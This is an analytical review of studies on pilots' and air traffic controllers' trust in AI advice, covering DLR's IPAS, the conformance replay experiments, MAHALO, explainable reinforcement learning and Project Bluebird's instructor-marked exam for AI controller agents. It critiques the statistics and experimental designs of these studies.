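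That difference is statistically borderline. Ternus used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every pilot in one group with every pilot in the other, for a total of 81 pairs. The pilot with the extra pages gave the higher rating in 61.5 of them, counting ties as half, compared with an average of 40.5 expected by chance. In standard tables, the 5% threshold is 60 for a one-sided test and 64 for a two-sided one. The trust questionnaires also contained 42 statements that both groups rated twice. If Ternus tested all 84 comparisons, about four would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

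There is some reason to think the effect was real. Several pilots forgot that they could tap a message for an explanation, and two of the three whose ratings changed most notably between flights started using the explanations only on the second flight, after a reminder. Their forgetting also points to a weakness of explanations on demand, since a crew under pressure could easily forget them too.

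Even a solid difference would show only that pilots *felt* better able to judge how far to trust the system. All the measures were self-reports, as Ternus acknowledges, and the experiment included no deliberately wrong messages.

The pilots' comments are more useful for design. Pilots particularly valued the data source, and four who didn't have the extra pages asked for one unprompted. Many were unsure what they would gain from the confidence level, and several said they would need experience with the system to judge it. When Ternus asked what they would want to know in a diversion, six mentioned the capacity of nearby airports and where other aircraft were heading, which is the information the aid left out in the Hanover experiment.

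*Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, June 2026) again compared two versions of IPAS and concluded that more transparency doesn't necessarily raise trust, but helps pilots assess whether their trust is appropriate. Only DLR staff can open the full poster. Its public summary doesn't say whether the data are new, so the poster may restate the 2024 result rather than independently support it.

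### Training a model on pilots' rankings

Ternus wrote the advice by hand, but a working system needs a way to generate it. DLR proposes to learn from pilots' own choices. In late 2022, 46 people took an online survey for pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 family. They ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios, although not everyone completed all 12. For each airport, they saw seven facts: its distance from the original destination, expected braking conditions, spare runway length, crosswind, tailwind, fuel remaining and number of runways.

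*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* describes how researchers turned these answers into training data. They first combined each airport's rankings into one score, with first places counting most. An earlier study of the same survey, by Djartov, Papenfuß and Wies, in *Wings of Wisdom*, used a simple version of this score:

score = first places + (second places ÷ 2) + (third places ÷ 3)

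An airport that 20 pilots ranked first, 12 second and 9 third would therefore score 20 + 6 + 3 = 29.

Twelve scenarios are too few to train a model, so the researchers recombined the airports. The survey had 36 airports (12 × 3), which can form C(36,3) = 7,140 groups of three, the same as the number of cases in the 2026 study. Pilots had not ranked the new groups, so the researchers used a formula to score them. The formula matched each new group to the most similar original scenario, then gave each airport in the group a weighted average of that scenario's scores, with more similar airports counting more. If the original airports scored 30, 12 and 6, and their weights were 4, 1 and 1, the airport in the new group would score (4 × 30 + 12 + 6)/6 = 23. The airport with the highest score in each group became the "correct" choice.

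The researchers then trained three models to predict that choice from 21 inputs, the seven facts about each of the three airports. Two of the models were learning classifier systems, which evolve a set of IF-THEN rules by keeping and varying the rules that predict well. The third was a neural network, whose reasoning is harder to inspect.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rules with ellipsoid conditions | 86.3% |
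| Neural network | 82.2% |
| Rules with rectangular conditions | 78.3% |

### What an IF-THEN rule looks like

A rectangular rule sets a lower and an upper limit for each input. An invented example might read:

> IF airport A has 800 to 1,600 metres of spare runway
> AND airport A has a crosswind of 2 to 14 knots
> AND airport B has a crosswind of 20 to 35 knots
> THEN choose airport A.

Any input that the rule doesn't mention can take any value. A pilot could check such a rule quickly, but several rules may apply to one case, and the model then has to combine their predictions.

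An ellipsoid rule instead measures how far a case is from a typical one. For airport A's spare runway and crosswind, it might apply when:

((runway − 1,200)/400)² + ((crosswind − 8)/6)² ≤ 1

With 1,200 metres to spare and a 12-knot crosswind, the left side is 0 + 0.44, so the rule applies. With 850 metres and 13 knots, it is 0.77 + 0.69 = 1.46, so the rule doesn't apply, even though both values are within the limits of the rectangular rule. An ellipsoid can therefore exclude a combination of two drawbacks that are each acceptable alone. The model can also tilt the ellipsoid, for example to allow more crosswind when there is more spare runway.

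The most accurate rules are thus harder to read, especially with 21 inputs. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* acknowledges that ellipsoid rules are difficult to interpret, but concludes that they offer the best balance of accuracy and transparency. The study did not test whether pilots could understand either kind of rule, so there is little evidence that the ellipsoid rules are transparent.

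### What 86% accuracy measures

The 86.3% mostly measures agreement with the labelling formula, since pilots ranked only 12 of the possible groups. A program that ran the formula would score 100%. It might also be easier to explain, because it could show the crew the most similar survey scenario and how pilots ranked the airports there.

The expansion also made the test easier. The researchers set aside 20% of the cases at random, but those cases contained the same 36 airports as the training data. Each airport appears in 595 groups, about 417 of which would be in the training set. The models were therefore tested on new combinations of familiar airports, but a crew in service could face airports unlike any in the survey.

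The test set of 1,428 cases makes the result look precise to within about two percentage points. A fairer test would set aside whole scenarios before the expansion and compare the model's choices with what pilots chose. But with only 12 scenarios, a model that got 10 right would have a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of about 52% to 98%.

Djartov and colleagues' earlier model, which also used ellipsoid rules, reached an accuracy of about 60% on 1,000 cases generated from the survey. The newer model's accuracy is much higher, but no new answers from pilots were collected for it. The labelling, the number of cases and the training all changed, so the increase doesn't show that the newer model reflects pilots' views better.

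Even the ranking of the three models may partly reflect the formula, which labels cases by their distance from known examples. Ellipsoid rules also use distance, which could give them an advantage over rectangular ones.

### Whether pilots' preferences make good advice

Even a model that predicted pilots' choices perfectly would give good advice only if those choices were good, and the survey did not independently measure whether they were. Djartov and colleagues note that the scenarios were deliberately extreme, with no clear right answer, and that pilots were closely divided on some of them.

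Pooling many pilots' choices removes some individual mistakes. If 45 pilots choose independently between two airports, and each has a 60% chance of picking the safer one, the majority will pick it about 91% of the time. But if a shared habit lowers each pilot's chance to 40%, the majority will pick it only about 9% of the time.

The preference for long runways in NASA's 2010 trials may be a habit of this kind. In the DLR survey, spare runway length was the factor most closely linked to pilots' preferences, with an average correlation of 0.94, though this figure is rough because each correlation came from only three airports. The preference is often sensible, since running off the end of a runway is very dangerous. But the survey left out visibility, so a model trained on it couldn't learn when poor visibility should outweigh a long runway.

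The survey also described an aircraft with no technical failures and gave no reason for the diversion. Pilots who had lost an engine might care much more about distance. They might also care about hospitals or traffic, which were not among the seven facts.

Pilots may accept advice more easily when it resembles their own choice, an effect researchers have studied in controllers. This would reduce underreliance when the pilot is right, but would also make it harder to catch a mistake that the pilot and the system share.

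### Training and gradual introduction

IPAS is part of LOKI, a DLR project on how aviation staff and AI can work together. LOKI also developed a digital air traffic controller. From the start, DLR intended the project to produce guidelines for selecting and training the people who would use AI. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) summarises the results of four years' work with partners including EASA and the air traffic control providers of Germany and Austria. It concludes that trust depends on more than a system's performance, and recommends giving clear information about what the AI can and cannot do, providing suitable training, and introducing new functions gradually.

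IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, is wary of making trust itself the goal. It argues that trust should result from transparency, thorough certification and training. It wants professionals to have only "an appropriate level of trust" and to challenge the AI's outputs when necessary.

Gradual introduction would give pilots time to learn how a system behaves, but they might judge it on too few experiences. One of the pilots in Ternus's experiment said that after three good experiences you think a system is very good. If a system's recommendations are right three times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

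Pilots may also learn little about one function from using another. A pilot could receive hundreds of accurate messages about icing and crosswinds without learning whether the system makes good recommendations after an engine failure. Simulator training could help, because instructors can show pilots wrong recommendations that they might not see in years of normal flying.

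## Controllers and machine solutions that resemble their own

Air traffic controllers often have several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart, and they don't all choose the same one. A controller may reject a safe recommendation because they would have solved the problem differently. For more than a decade, researchers have tested whether controllers accept recommendations more readily when they resemble the controllers' own solutions.

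### One conflict, several safe answers

Suppose two airliners are flying level at the same altitude at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, on tracks that cross at a right angle. If nobody intervenes, both will reach the crossing point in ten minutes. The controller has to keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

The controller could change either aircraft's altitude, turn either one to pass behind the other, slow one down, or turn both slightly so that they share the delay. The controller also chooses how large a change to make. If a detour makes aircraft A cross one minute after aircraft B, they are closest when B is 4 miles past the crossing point and A is 4 miles short of it. The distance between them is then √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 miles, which is slightly more than the legal minimum. A delay of a minute and a half gives 8.5 miles.

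Software that minimises extra distance would choose the shorter delay. A controller might prefer the longer one because it needs less watching and leaves room for a pilot who is slow to turn. Another controller might turn B instead. All of these solutions are safe, so a rejection doesn't mean anyone has made a mistake.

In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) uses the title phrase to mean how closely a system's way of solving a problem matches its user's. Poor acceptance by controllers had hampered several earlier tools for resolving conflicts between aircraft, and Westin links this partly to mismatches between the software's strategy and the controller's. EUROCONTROL had tried to base one such tool on solutions that controllers typically use, but the tool's advice still wasn't guaranteed to match what a particular controller would do.

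### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst avoided this problem by recording controllers' solutions and later playing them back as machine advice, without using any conflict-solving software.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, with an average of 2.5 years' experience. Twelve were working en route traffic, three were finishing en route training, and one worked in a tower. In the first week, they solved conflicts by hand in 16 two-minute scenarios. The researchers made these scenarios from four conflicts, rotating each to four different angles and renaming the waypoints. All the aircraft stayed at one altitude, so controllers could change only heading and speed.

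Two weeks later, the same controllers worked the same traffic with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its recommendations were the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable ones. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, and could solve the conflict themselves if they rejected it. Afterwards, they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

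| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average rating | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.007 or lower). But the amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as resemblance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quieter ones. Westin suggests that they evaluated the advice less thoroughly under time pressure.

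The agreement ratings are consistent with this explanation. Controllers rated their own solutions 0.61 standard deviations higher than a colleague's in quiet traffic, but only 0.33 higher in busy traffic. The difference between traffic levels was not quite significant (p = 0.095). If it is real, controllers favored their own solutions less in busy traffic, when they most needed help.

### What replay isolates

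A controller may reject advice from ordinary software because it is poor or merely because it is unfamiliar. Replaying controllers' earlier solutions as recommendations makes poor advice a less likely explanation, because every recommendation came from a controller and the researchers told participants that the recommendations would always solve the conflict. Replay also tests the best case for software trained to imitate controllers, since no such software could match an earlier solution more closely than an exact copy.

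Even so, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 recommendations based on their own solutions, or 25%. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the figure as 61, or 23.8%.)

Even with replay, the two sets of advice may not have been equally good. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of the conflicts may have made some solutions better than others, for example because they required a shorter detour. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict in the obvious way and 4 solve it in another way. Most of the controllers' own solutions will then be the obvious one. But those 12 can only receive a different solution from the other 4, so most of the colleagues' solutions they are shown will be the less popular one.

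If every controller accepted the popular solution 80% of the time and the unpopular one 50% of the time, regardless of their own earlier choice, acceptance would be:

- own solution: (12 × 80% + 4 × 50%) / 16 = 72.5%
- colleague's solution: (12 × 50% + 4 × 80%) / 16 = 57.5%

These invented figures nearly reproduce the experiment's result, even though no controller in the example cares whether the advice resembles their own work. A better test would compare, for each solution, how often controllers who had used it accepted it with how often the others did.

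Controllers can also be inconsistent with themselves, which causes a different problem. A controller who turned aircraft A to the right in the first week might prefer to turn aircraft B to the left in the last week, but the experiment would still count a replay of the first solution as a match. This mislabelling would tend to hide some of the benefit of a true match.

It also makes the 25% hard to interpret. If a controller repeats an earlier choice 70% of the time, always accepts advice that matches their current preference, and accepts half of all other advice, they will reject 15% of their own earlier solutions without any bias against machines.

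### Why controllers rejected themselves

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, studied 14 Swedish controllers to look for the cause. Each controller solved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand, with other scenarios in between to disguise the repetition.

Controllers were more consistent in their general strategy, such as passing behind, than in the details. Seven always turned an aircraft behind the other one, four always turned it in front, and three did each twice. But only three controllers consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Replaying one solution also copies the details, including some the controller may have chosen almost arbitrarily.

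Controllers' stated preferences were also an unreliable guide to how they solved the conflict. Seven consistently had aircraft A pass behind B, and only one consistently did the reverse. When asked their preference, none said they would take A behind B, and four said they would take B behind A. A developer who personalised the software from interviews could easily build in a style that controllers don't use.

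Five experienced controllers then received advice that the researchers described as coming either from a controller or from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, so acceptance was too high to show any effect of the source or of resemblance to their own solutions. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. On a questionnaire, the controllers considered the solutions attributed to a controller safer and more like their own, although they were identical to those attributed to automation.

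The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations that matched their style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 that didn't (66.7%). The difference was not statistically significant, and Westin and colleagues are too generous in describing it as a replication of the original result. They showed more convincingly that inconsistency could explain why the Irish controllers had rejected their own solutions, though they couldn't confirm that it was the reason.

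### MAHALO's personal models

MAHALO, a European research project, used machine learning to generate the advice and varied conformance and transparency together. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* presents the possible combinations as four kinds of AI:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Low conformance | "Stupid" | "Peculiar" |
| High conformance | "Confusing" | "Perfect" |

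The labels are based on the assumption that a solution like the controller's own is "the right thing." That is reasonable for predicting what controllers will accept, but not for judging what is best for the traffic.

Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe the main experiment, which had usable data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. They were much more experienced than the Irish group, with averages of 21 and 17 years. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they returned to handle two of the same conflicts with three kinds of advice:

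- **Personal** advice followed patterns in that controller's own solutions.
- **Group** advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions.
- **Optimal** advice used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. It aimed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, and took no account of controllers' preferences.

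The simplest display showed the advice only as a line for the new heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the third also included a written explanation of the solution, including its target separation. Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display for both conflicts.

The personal models used less machine learning than the project had intended. Six solutions to each conflict were too few to train a reliable network for each controller, so the researchers built the models by looking for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it, and how much separation they left.

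### When impersonal advice won

The results were inconsistent across countries and conflicts. Controllers rated how much they agreed with each recommendation, with these significant differences:

| Angle between the aircraft's tracks | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| 68 degrees | Optimal above personal and group | Personal and optimal above group |
| 134 degrees | No overall difference | Personal and group above optimal |

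In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers agreed most with the optimal advice, which ignored their preferences. They changed its planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 miles for the personal advice. They also rated the optimal advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was, and this difference was significant with the simplest display. In this conflict, the personal models evidently failed to capture what the controllers recognised as their own way of working.

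The "optimal" advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy, it aimed for a separation of about 7 miles and appeared 20 seconds into the scenario. In Sweden, it aimed for about 10.5 miles and appeared after more than 90 seconds. Swedish controllers may have disliked the optimal advice because it came late and left an unnecessarily wide gap, rather than because it was impersonal.

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The Swedish results give this some support, since personal advice was among the better-rated kinds in both conflicts. The Italian results do not support it. The Italian controllers could modify advice but not reject it outright, so their responses are not directly comparable with acceptance in the replay experiment.

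### More explanation, slightly less agreement

MAHALO's researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. They found no significant overall effect, and the trend was in the opposite direction.

The researchers think that showing the planned separation probably made it easier for controllers to see when it differed from what they wanted. They split each country's controllers into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimal advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, with the fullest explanation, the median change to the planned separation was zero in the closer group and 2.57 miles in the other.

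This pattern is only suggestive. Seven measures, three displays, two conflicts and two countries allow 84 comparisons between the groups. Eleven were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and one of the eleven was in the opposite direction. The measures are also related, so a chance difference in one could easily appear in others.

If the explanation is right, the fall in acceptance is not a failure. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help a controller decide whether a solution suits the situation, even if this means more rejections. However, MAHALO tested this with solutions that varied in how well they matched controllers' preferences, not with solutions that contained errors. A controller who notices an uncomfortably small gap between two aircraft on the display may not notice that the software has the wrong speed for one of them.

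An earlier study of 12 aerospace students, *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories* (Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues, 2014), also found no simple benefit. Transparency had no overall effect on how often the students accepted advice, but its effect depended significantly on the geometry of the conflict. The students weren't controllers, and Goritzlehner and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment with a larger group of professionals.

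*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* compared a display that stated the variables behind the software's advice with one that let users infer them. Acceptance did not differ significantly between the two groups, which had only 16 participants in total. Cartocci (2024), in *Examining decision-making in air traffic control*, reports a test of three levels of explanation with 10 expert controllers and 11 students, and concludes that explanations are not always necessary. These studies give designers little reason to expect transparency to reliably increase acceptance, but they are too small to show that it makes no difference.

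### Copying the user or offering a second opinion

The main argument for matching advice to the user is that controllers gain little from a tool they always overrule, and must spend time assessing each recommendation before they reject it. Advice in a familiar style is probably also quicker to check, as the response times in the replay experiment suggest.

The main objection, which also applies to DLR's model of pilots' choices, is that a system that copies its users can also copy their errors. Suppose a controller and an aid each misjudge one conflict in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one conflict in 10,000, and when only one is wrong, their disagreement will usually prompt a second look. A perfect copy of the controller would misjudge the same conflicts and always agree with the controller, who might find this reassuring even though it would be no evidence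 that the solution was safe.

Software built from a controller's usual work could catch an uncharacteristic slip when the controller was tired, but it could not correct a bad habit. The controller might also check its advice less carefully because it looked familiar. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust independently of how well they perform. None of the replay or MAHALO experiments deliberately included unsafe advice, so they don't show whether a familiar style would make controllers more likely to miss an error.

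Controllers hand over traffic to one another and need to understand what the previous controller was doing and why. Westin and colleagues note that advice tailored to one controller could make this harder.

One way to reduce the conflict is to mix the two aims. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes a method by Guleria and colleagues that generates several solutions and scores each one for conformance and efficiency:

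total score = *w* × conformance + (1 − *w*) × efficiency

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1. With equal weights, a solution that scores 0.85 for conformance and 0.80 for efficiency has a total of 0.825. It would rank above both an inefficient exact match (1.0 and 0.4, for a total of 0.70) and an unfamiliar solution with the highest efficiency (0.3 and 1.0, for a total of 0.65). Controllers in Guleria and colleagues' study liked the closest match best, followed closely by the balanced advice, and liked the purely efficient advice less.

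Personalisation also takes a lot of data. For an earlier study, Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflict scenarios to model just two controllers, and the models could suggest only heading changes. The controller with more radar experience accepted the other's solution only if it looked identical to their own, while the less experienced controller was more open to alternatives. If this holds more widely, controllers with the most fixed habits would be the least likely to accept a solution that differs from their own.

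Westin and colleagues suggest starting with advice that closely matches the controller's own solutions, then gradually making it less similar and more efficient as trust grows. This would help at the start, when controllers may avoid a tool they don't yet trust and so never get the experience they need to trust it. But trust built on familiar solutions could make controllers accept the later, unfamiliar ones too easily.

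It might be safer for the software to use a controller's preferences only to choose among solutions that have passed an independent safety check. The MAHALO researchers suggest letting controllers adjust some settings, and consider preferred separation the most promising one. A controller who prefers a gap of 8 miles could then get it without the software also copying how that controller detects conflicts.

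Controllers may want to keep checking a machine's solutions whether or not they resemble their own. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a European Commission summary of MAHALO, controllers were open to using the system but less keen to accept every solution or act on its output without inspecting it first.

### Explaining advice learned by trial and error

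Reinforcement learning is harder to explain because the software learns its own way of choosing actions, usually stored in the many numerical weights of a neural network. MAHALO tested reinforcement-learning advice with explanations on controllers, but the explanations described the solution, such as its planned separation, not how the software had learned to choose it. More recent work tries to show what influences the software's choices.

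Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained software to guide one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. At each step, it could turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or keep going straight. A neural network estimated the total future reward for each action, called its Q-value, and chose the highest. To explain a decision, Mehmeti and colleagues calculated how sensitive that highest value was to each input:

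saliency of input *i* = ∂Q_max / ∂s_i

Here, s_i is an input such as the aircraft's heading. A bar chart showed the position of the no-fly zone as the most important input when the aircraft was near the zone, and the distance to the target as more important later.

This sounds sensible, but the chart doesn't show why the software turned left rather than right, since both values could be equally sensitive to the zone. The zone also stayed in one place in Mehmeti and colleagues' setup, so the network could not learn what would happen if the zone moved. This makes the network's sensitivity to the zone's position hard to interpret. Mehmeti and colleagues did not test the charts with controllers.

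Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, tested explanations with 26 people from industry and science, but does not describe the participants specifically as controllers. One explanation showed which aircraft most influenced the software, another mapped which action it would take in different situations, and a third used readable rules to show whether it was currently prioritising the route or avoiding a conflict.

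The explanations improved participants' understanding by 19% to 61%, depending on the task, while trust rose by only 0.22 on a five-point scale.

Other recent work involves controllers but not reinforcement learning. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, used workshops with expert controllers to find out which tasks they would delegate to a digital assistant and when it should give explanations. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes letting controllers replay the reasoning of an agent called Mallard step by step during training and later review, when there is more time to study an explanation than during live traffic.

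In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two AI agents from Project Bluebird: Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which optimises the plans of several aircraft together. The display highlighted the other aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. Falcon's display also showed the routes it had planned.

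The highlighting helped controllers diagnose a fault. Hawk had treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a potential conflict, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. The gap between them would take 25 minutes to shrink by 5 miles, and the controllers judged that the aircraft "was never really relevant traffic." They found Falcon's fuller plans useful but harder to interpret.

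Seeing more of the agents' work did not always make controllers trust them more. One controller described becoming more and more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to act early enough on a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be both transparent and safe without earning controllers' trust, if its work falls short of their professional standards. Without an agreed way to assess an agent's work, it is hard to tell which of those standards the whole profession may share and which may be personal preferences.

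## Instructors marking AI controllers in Project Bluebird

Air traffic control has an agreed standard for trainees. In the UK, they have to pass a course built on requirements from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the aviation regulator. Project Bluebird has adapted that course for AI agents, so that the instructors who mark trainees can mark software in much the same way. Its exam measures how good an agent is, whereas most of the experiments with pilots and controllers measured how people responded to advice. Both measurements are needed to judge whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do.

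### A trainee course adapted for software

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs the UK's en route air traffic control. For now, its AI agents control simulated traffic by themselves. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, they could advise human controllers in future.

The Area Basic course lasts five months. Alongside classroom work, trainees control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in a fictional block of airspace called Medway, while an instructor guides them and someone else plays the pilots. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe how they turned the course into Machine Basic Training.

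They held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide what to test. They started from the 39 objectives that the college assesses through practical work, such as identifying separation problems, and left out subjects like aviation law that trainees show they know in written and oral exams. Instructors mark the agents on four competencies:

- **Safety:** keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, and making sure they will stay apart.
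- **Controlling:** giving timely and effective instructions on heading and altitude.
- **Planning:** anticipating conflicts and preparing for them.
- **Coordination:** delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed point and altitude.

The trainee course also covers communication and human factors, which Carvell and colleagues left out for now.

Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the three 30-minute tests are hidden from them, as they are from trainees. An instructor watches each test, grades each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and explains the grades in a written report. A certified assessor then uses the reports from all three tests to decide whether each competency is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may. A candidate must be satisfactory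 in every competency to pass.

The exam runs in BluebirdDT, a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of UK airspace that can also reproduce the college's exercises. To check how accurately it does this, Carvell and colleagues fed it instructions that trainees had given in the college's simulator. In each of the three tests, the aircraft were on average within 0.3 nautical miles horizontally and 40 feet vertically of their positions in the original runs. That is close enough to preserve the conflicts the college had designed into the exercises.

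BluebirdDT can also score agents automatically, for example on losses of separation, instructions issued and fuel burned. But *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) argues that these measures do not fully capture whether an agent's intentions were appropriate, which is why the project uses human markers as well.

### How closely the instructors agreed

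If instructors gave the same performance very different marks, an agent's result would depend on who marked it. To test whether instructors agree, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs, some controlled by trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors mark each run independently. Their agreement had a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64.

Spearman's rho measures how similarly two markers rank the same runs. When there are no ties, the formula is:

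ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here, n is the number of runs and d is the difference between the two ranks that a run receives. Suppose one instructor ranks five runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 3, 1, 2, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6, about the level in the study. These two instructors agree on which three runs are best and which two are worst, but not on the order within each group. With only four grades, many runs tie, and tied runs each receive the average of the ranks they span. Seven instructors form 21 pairs, and the mean rho is the average over all of them.

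Kendall's W measures agreement across the whole group. The calculation starts by adding up the ranks each run received. These totals spread out more when the instructors agree, because good runs then get low totals and bad runs get high ones. W is the spread of the totals as a share of the largest possible spread, so it is 1 when every instructor gives the same ranking. Seven instructors marking at random would get an average W of 1/7, or 0.14, so 0.64 is less impressive than it would be if chance gave zero.

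The two statistics are also related. When the same seven instructors rank every run, W = (1 + 6ρ)/7, where ρ is the mean rho, so a mean rho of 0.59 implies a W of about 0.65. The reported W of 0.64 is practically the same finding on a different scale and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

To rule out chance, Carvell and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the instructors' scores and recalculated both statistics. Both were clearly higher for the real scores than for the shuffled ones. The instructors were also about as consistent when marking agents as when marking trainees, although they had been trained to mark people.

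### Whether that agreement is enough for a safety decision

Beating shuffled scores shows only that the instructors were not marking at random, which is a low standard for a safety exam. Suppose marks follow a bell curve and each instructor would pass half of the runs. With a rho of 0.59, two instructors would disagree on around 29% of pass-or-fail decisions, compared with 50% if they marked at random.

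Using more markers would help. If rho is a fair measure of one instructor's reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of k instructors' marks:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This gives 0.59 for one instructor, 0.81 for three and 0.91 for seven. The exam appears to use one instructor per test. The certified assessor adds a second opinion but works from the instructors' reports, so the assessor would probably not learn of a hazard that an instructor missed.

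Rho also doesn't reflect differences in how strict the markers are. If one instructor marks every run a grade lower than a colleague does, their rho is a perfect 1, even though the stricter one may fail runs that the other would pass. Carvell and colleagues calculated a statistic that accounts for strictness, and say it gave similar results. They also found that most grades were close to the most common grade for the run. But the overall figures don't show how well instructors agreed about safety alone, or about borderline runs, where one marker's opinion is most likely to decide the result.

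The marks agree well enough for developers to judge which of two agents is better and what to work on, but a single set isn't reliable enough to decide whether an agent should advise on live traffic. The college doesn't rely on the exam alone to qualify people either, since trainees who pass go on to more advanced training first.

### Results for Hawk and Falcon

Carvell and colleagues have published results for two agents. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules, which its developers wrote using expert interviews, instructors' comments and training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and altitudes, then repeatedly adjusts the plans, searching for a safe and efficient combination.

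| Judged satisfactory? | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Revised Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a requirement for every plan. In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit altitudes, one by enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor wrote that Hawk's plans were short-term and did not always take the bigger picture into account. Hawk's developers then changed its rules so that it identified conflicts sooner and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, all of Hawk's aircraft left at the agreed altitude.

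The developers clearly learned more from the written reports than they could have from a count of errors. Hawk's improvement may not carry over to other traffic, however. Carvell and colleagues describe only three hidden tests, so Hawk apparently faced the same ones twice, and its developers had detailed comments on the first attempt. New hidden tests would show whether they fixed general weaknesses or partly tuned Hawk to those exercises.

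In January, instructors graded Hawk higher than Falcon for controlling. Carvell and colleagues attribute this to Hawk's more recognisable techniques. This raises the problem of strategic conformance again, because an instructor may mark down a good solution for being unfamiliar. But familiar techniques also have practical advantages. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* points out that optimised routes often look erratic to controllers and can be harder to express in standard radio phrases. A slightly shorter route may not justify an instruction that a pilot is more likely to misunderstand.

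One agent failed for a reason that would not apply to a human trainee. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the air navigation industry's trade association, Richard Cannon of NATS says that developers had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. As a result, it sometimes struggled with long-term planning, which caused it to fail. Cannon does not name the agent, but it may have been Falcon, whose method seems likely to need more computing power than Hawk's rules.

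Cannon concludes that the problem was processing power and that the underlying design was sound. That may be right, but the agent still deserved to fail, because controllers can't pause traffic while they think. Carvell and colleagues report no later result for Falcon, so if Falcon was the agent that failed, Cannon's diagnosis remains untested.

### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

The revised Hawk was satisfactory in three of its four competencies but not in safety, and the examiners' comments suggest that the remaining problems were serious. Pepper and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing it as close to a passing grade.

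Neither agent let two aircraft get too close. But the assessor noted "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured" with Falcon, and one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation with Hawk. Carvell and colleagues don't say which round the comments on Hawk come from. Either way, six failures in 90 minutes of traffic average one every 15 minutes.

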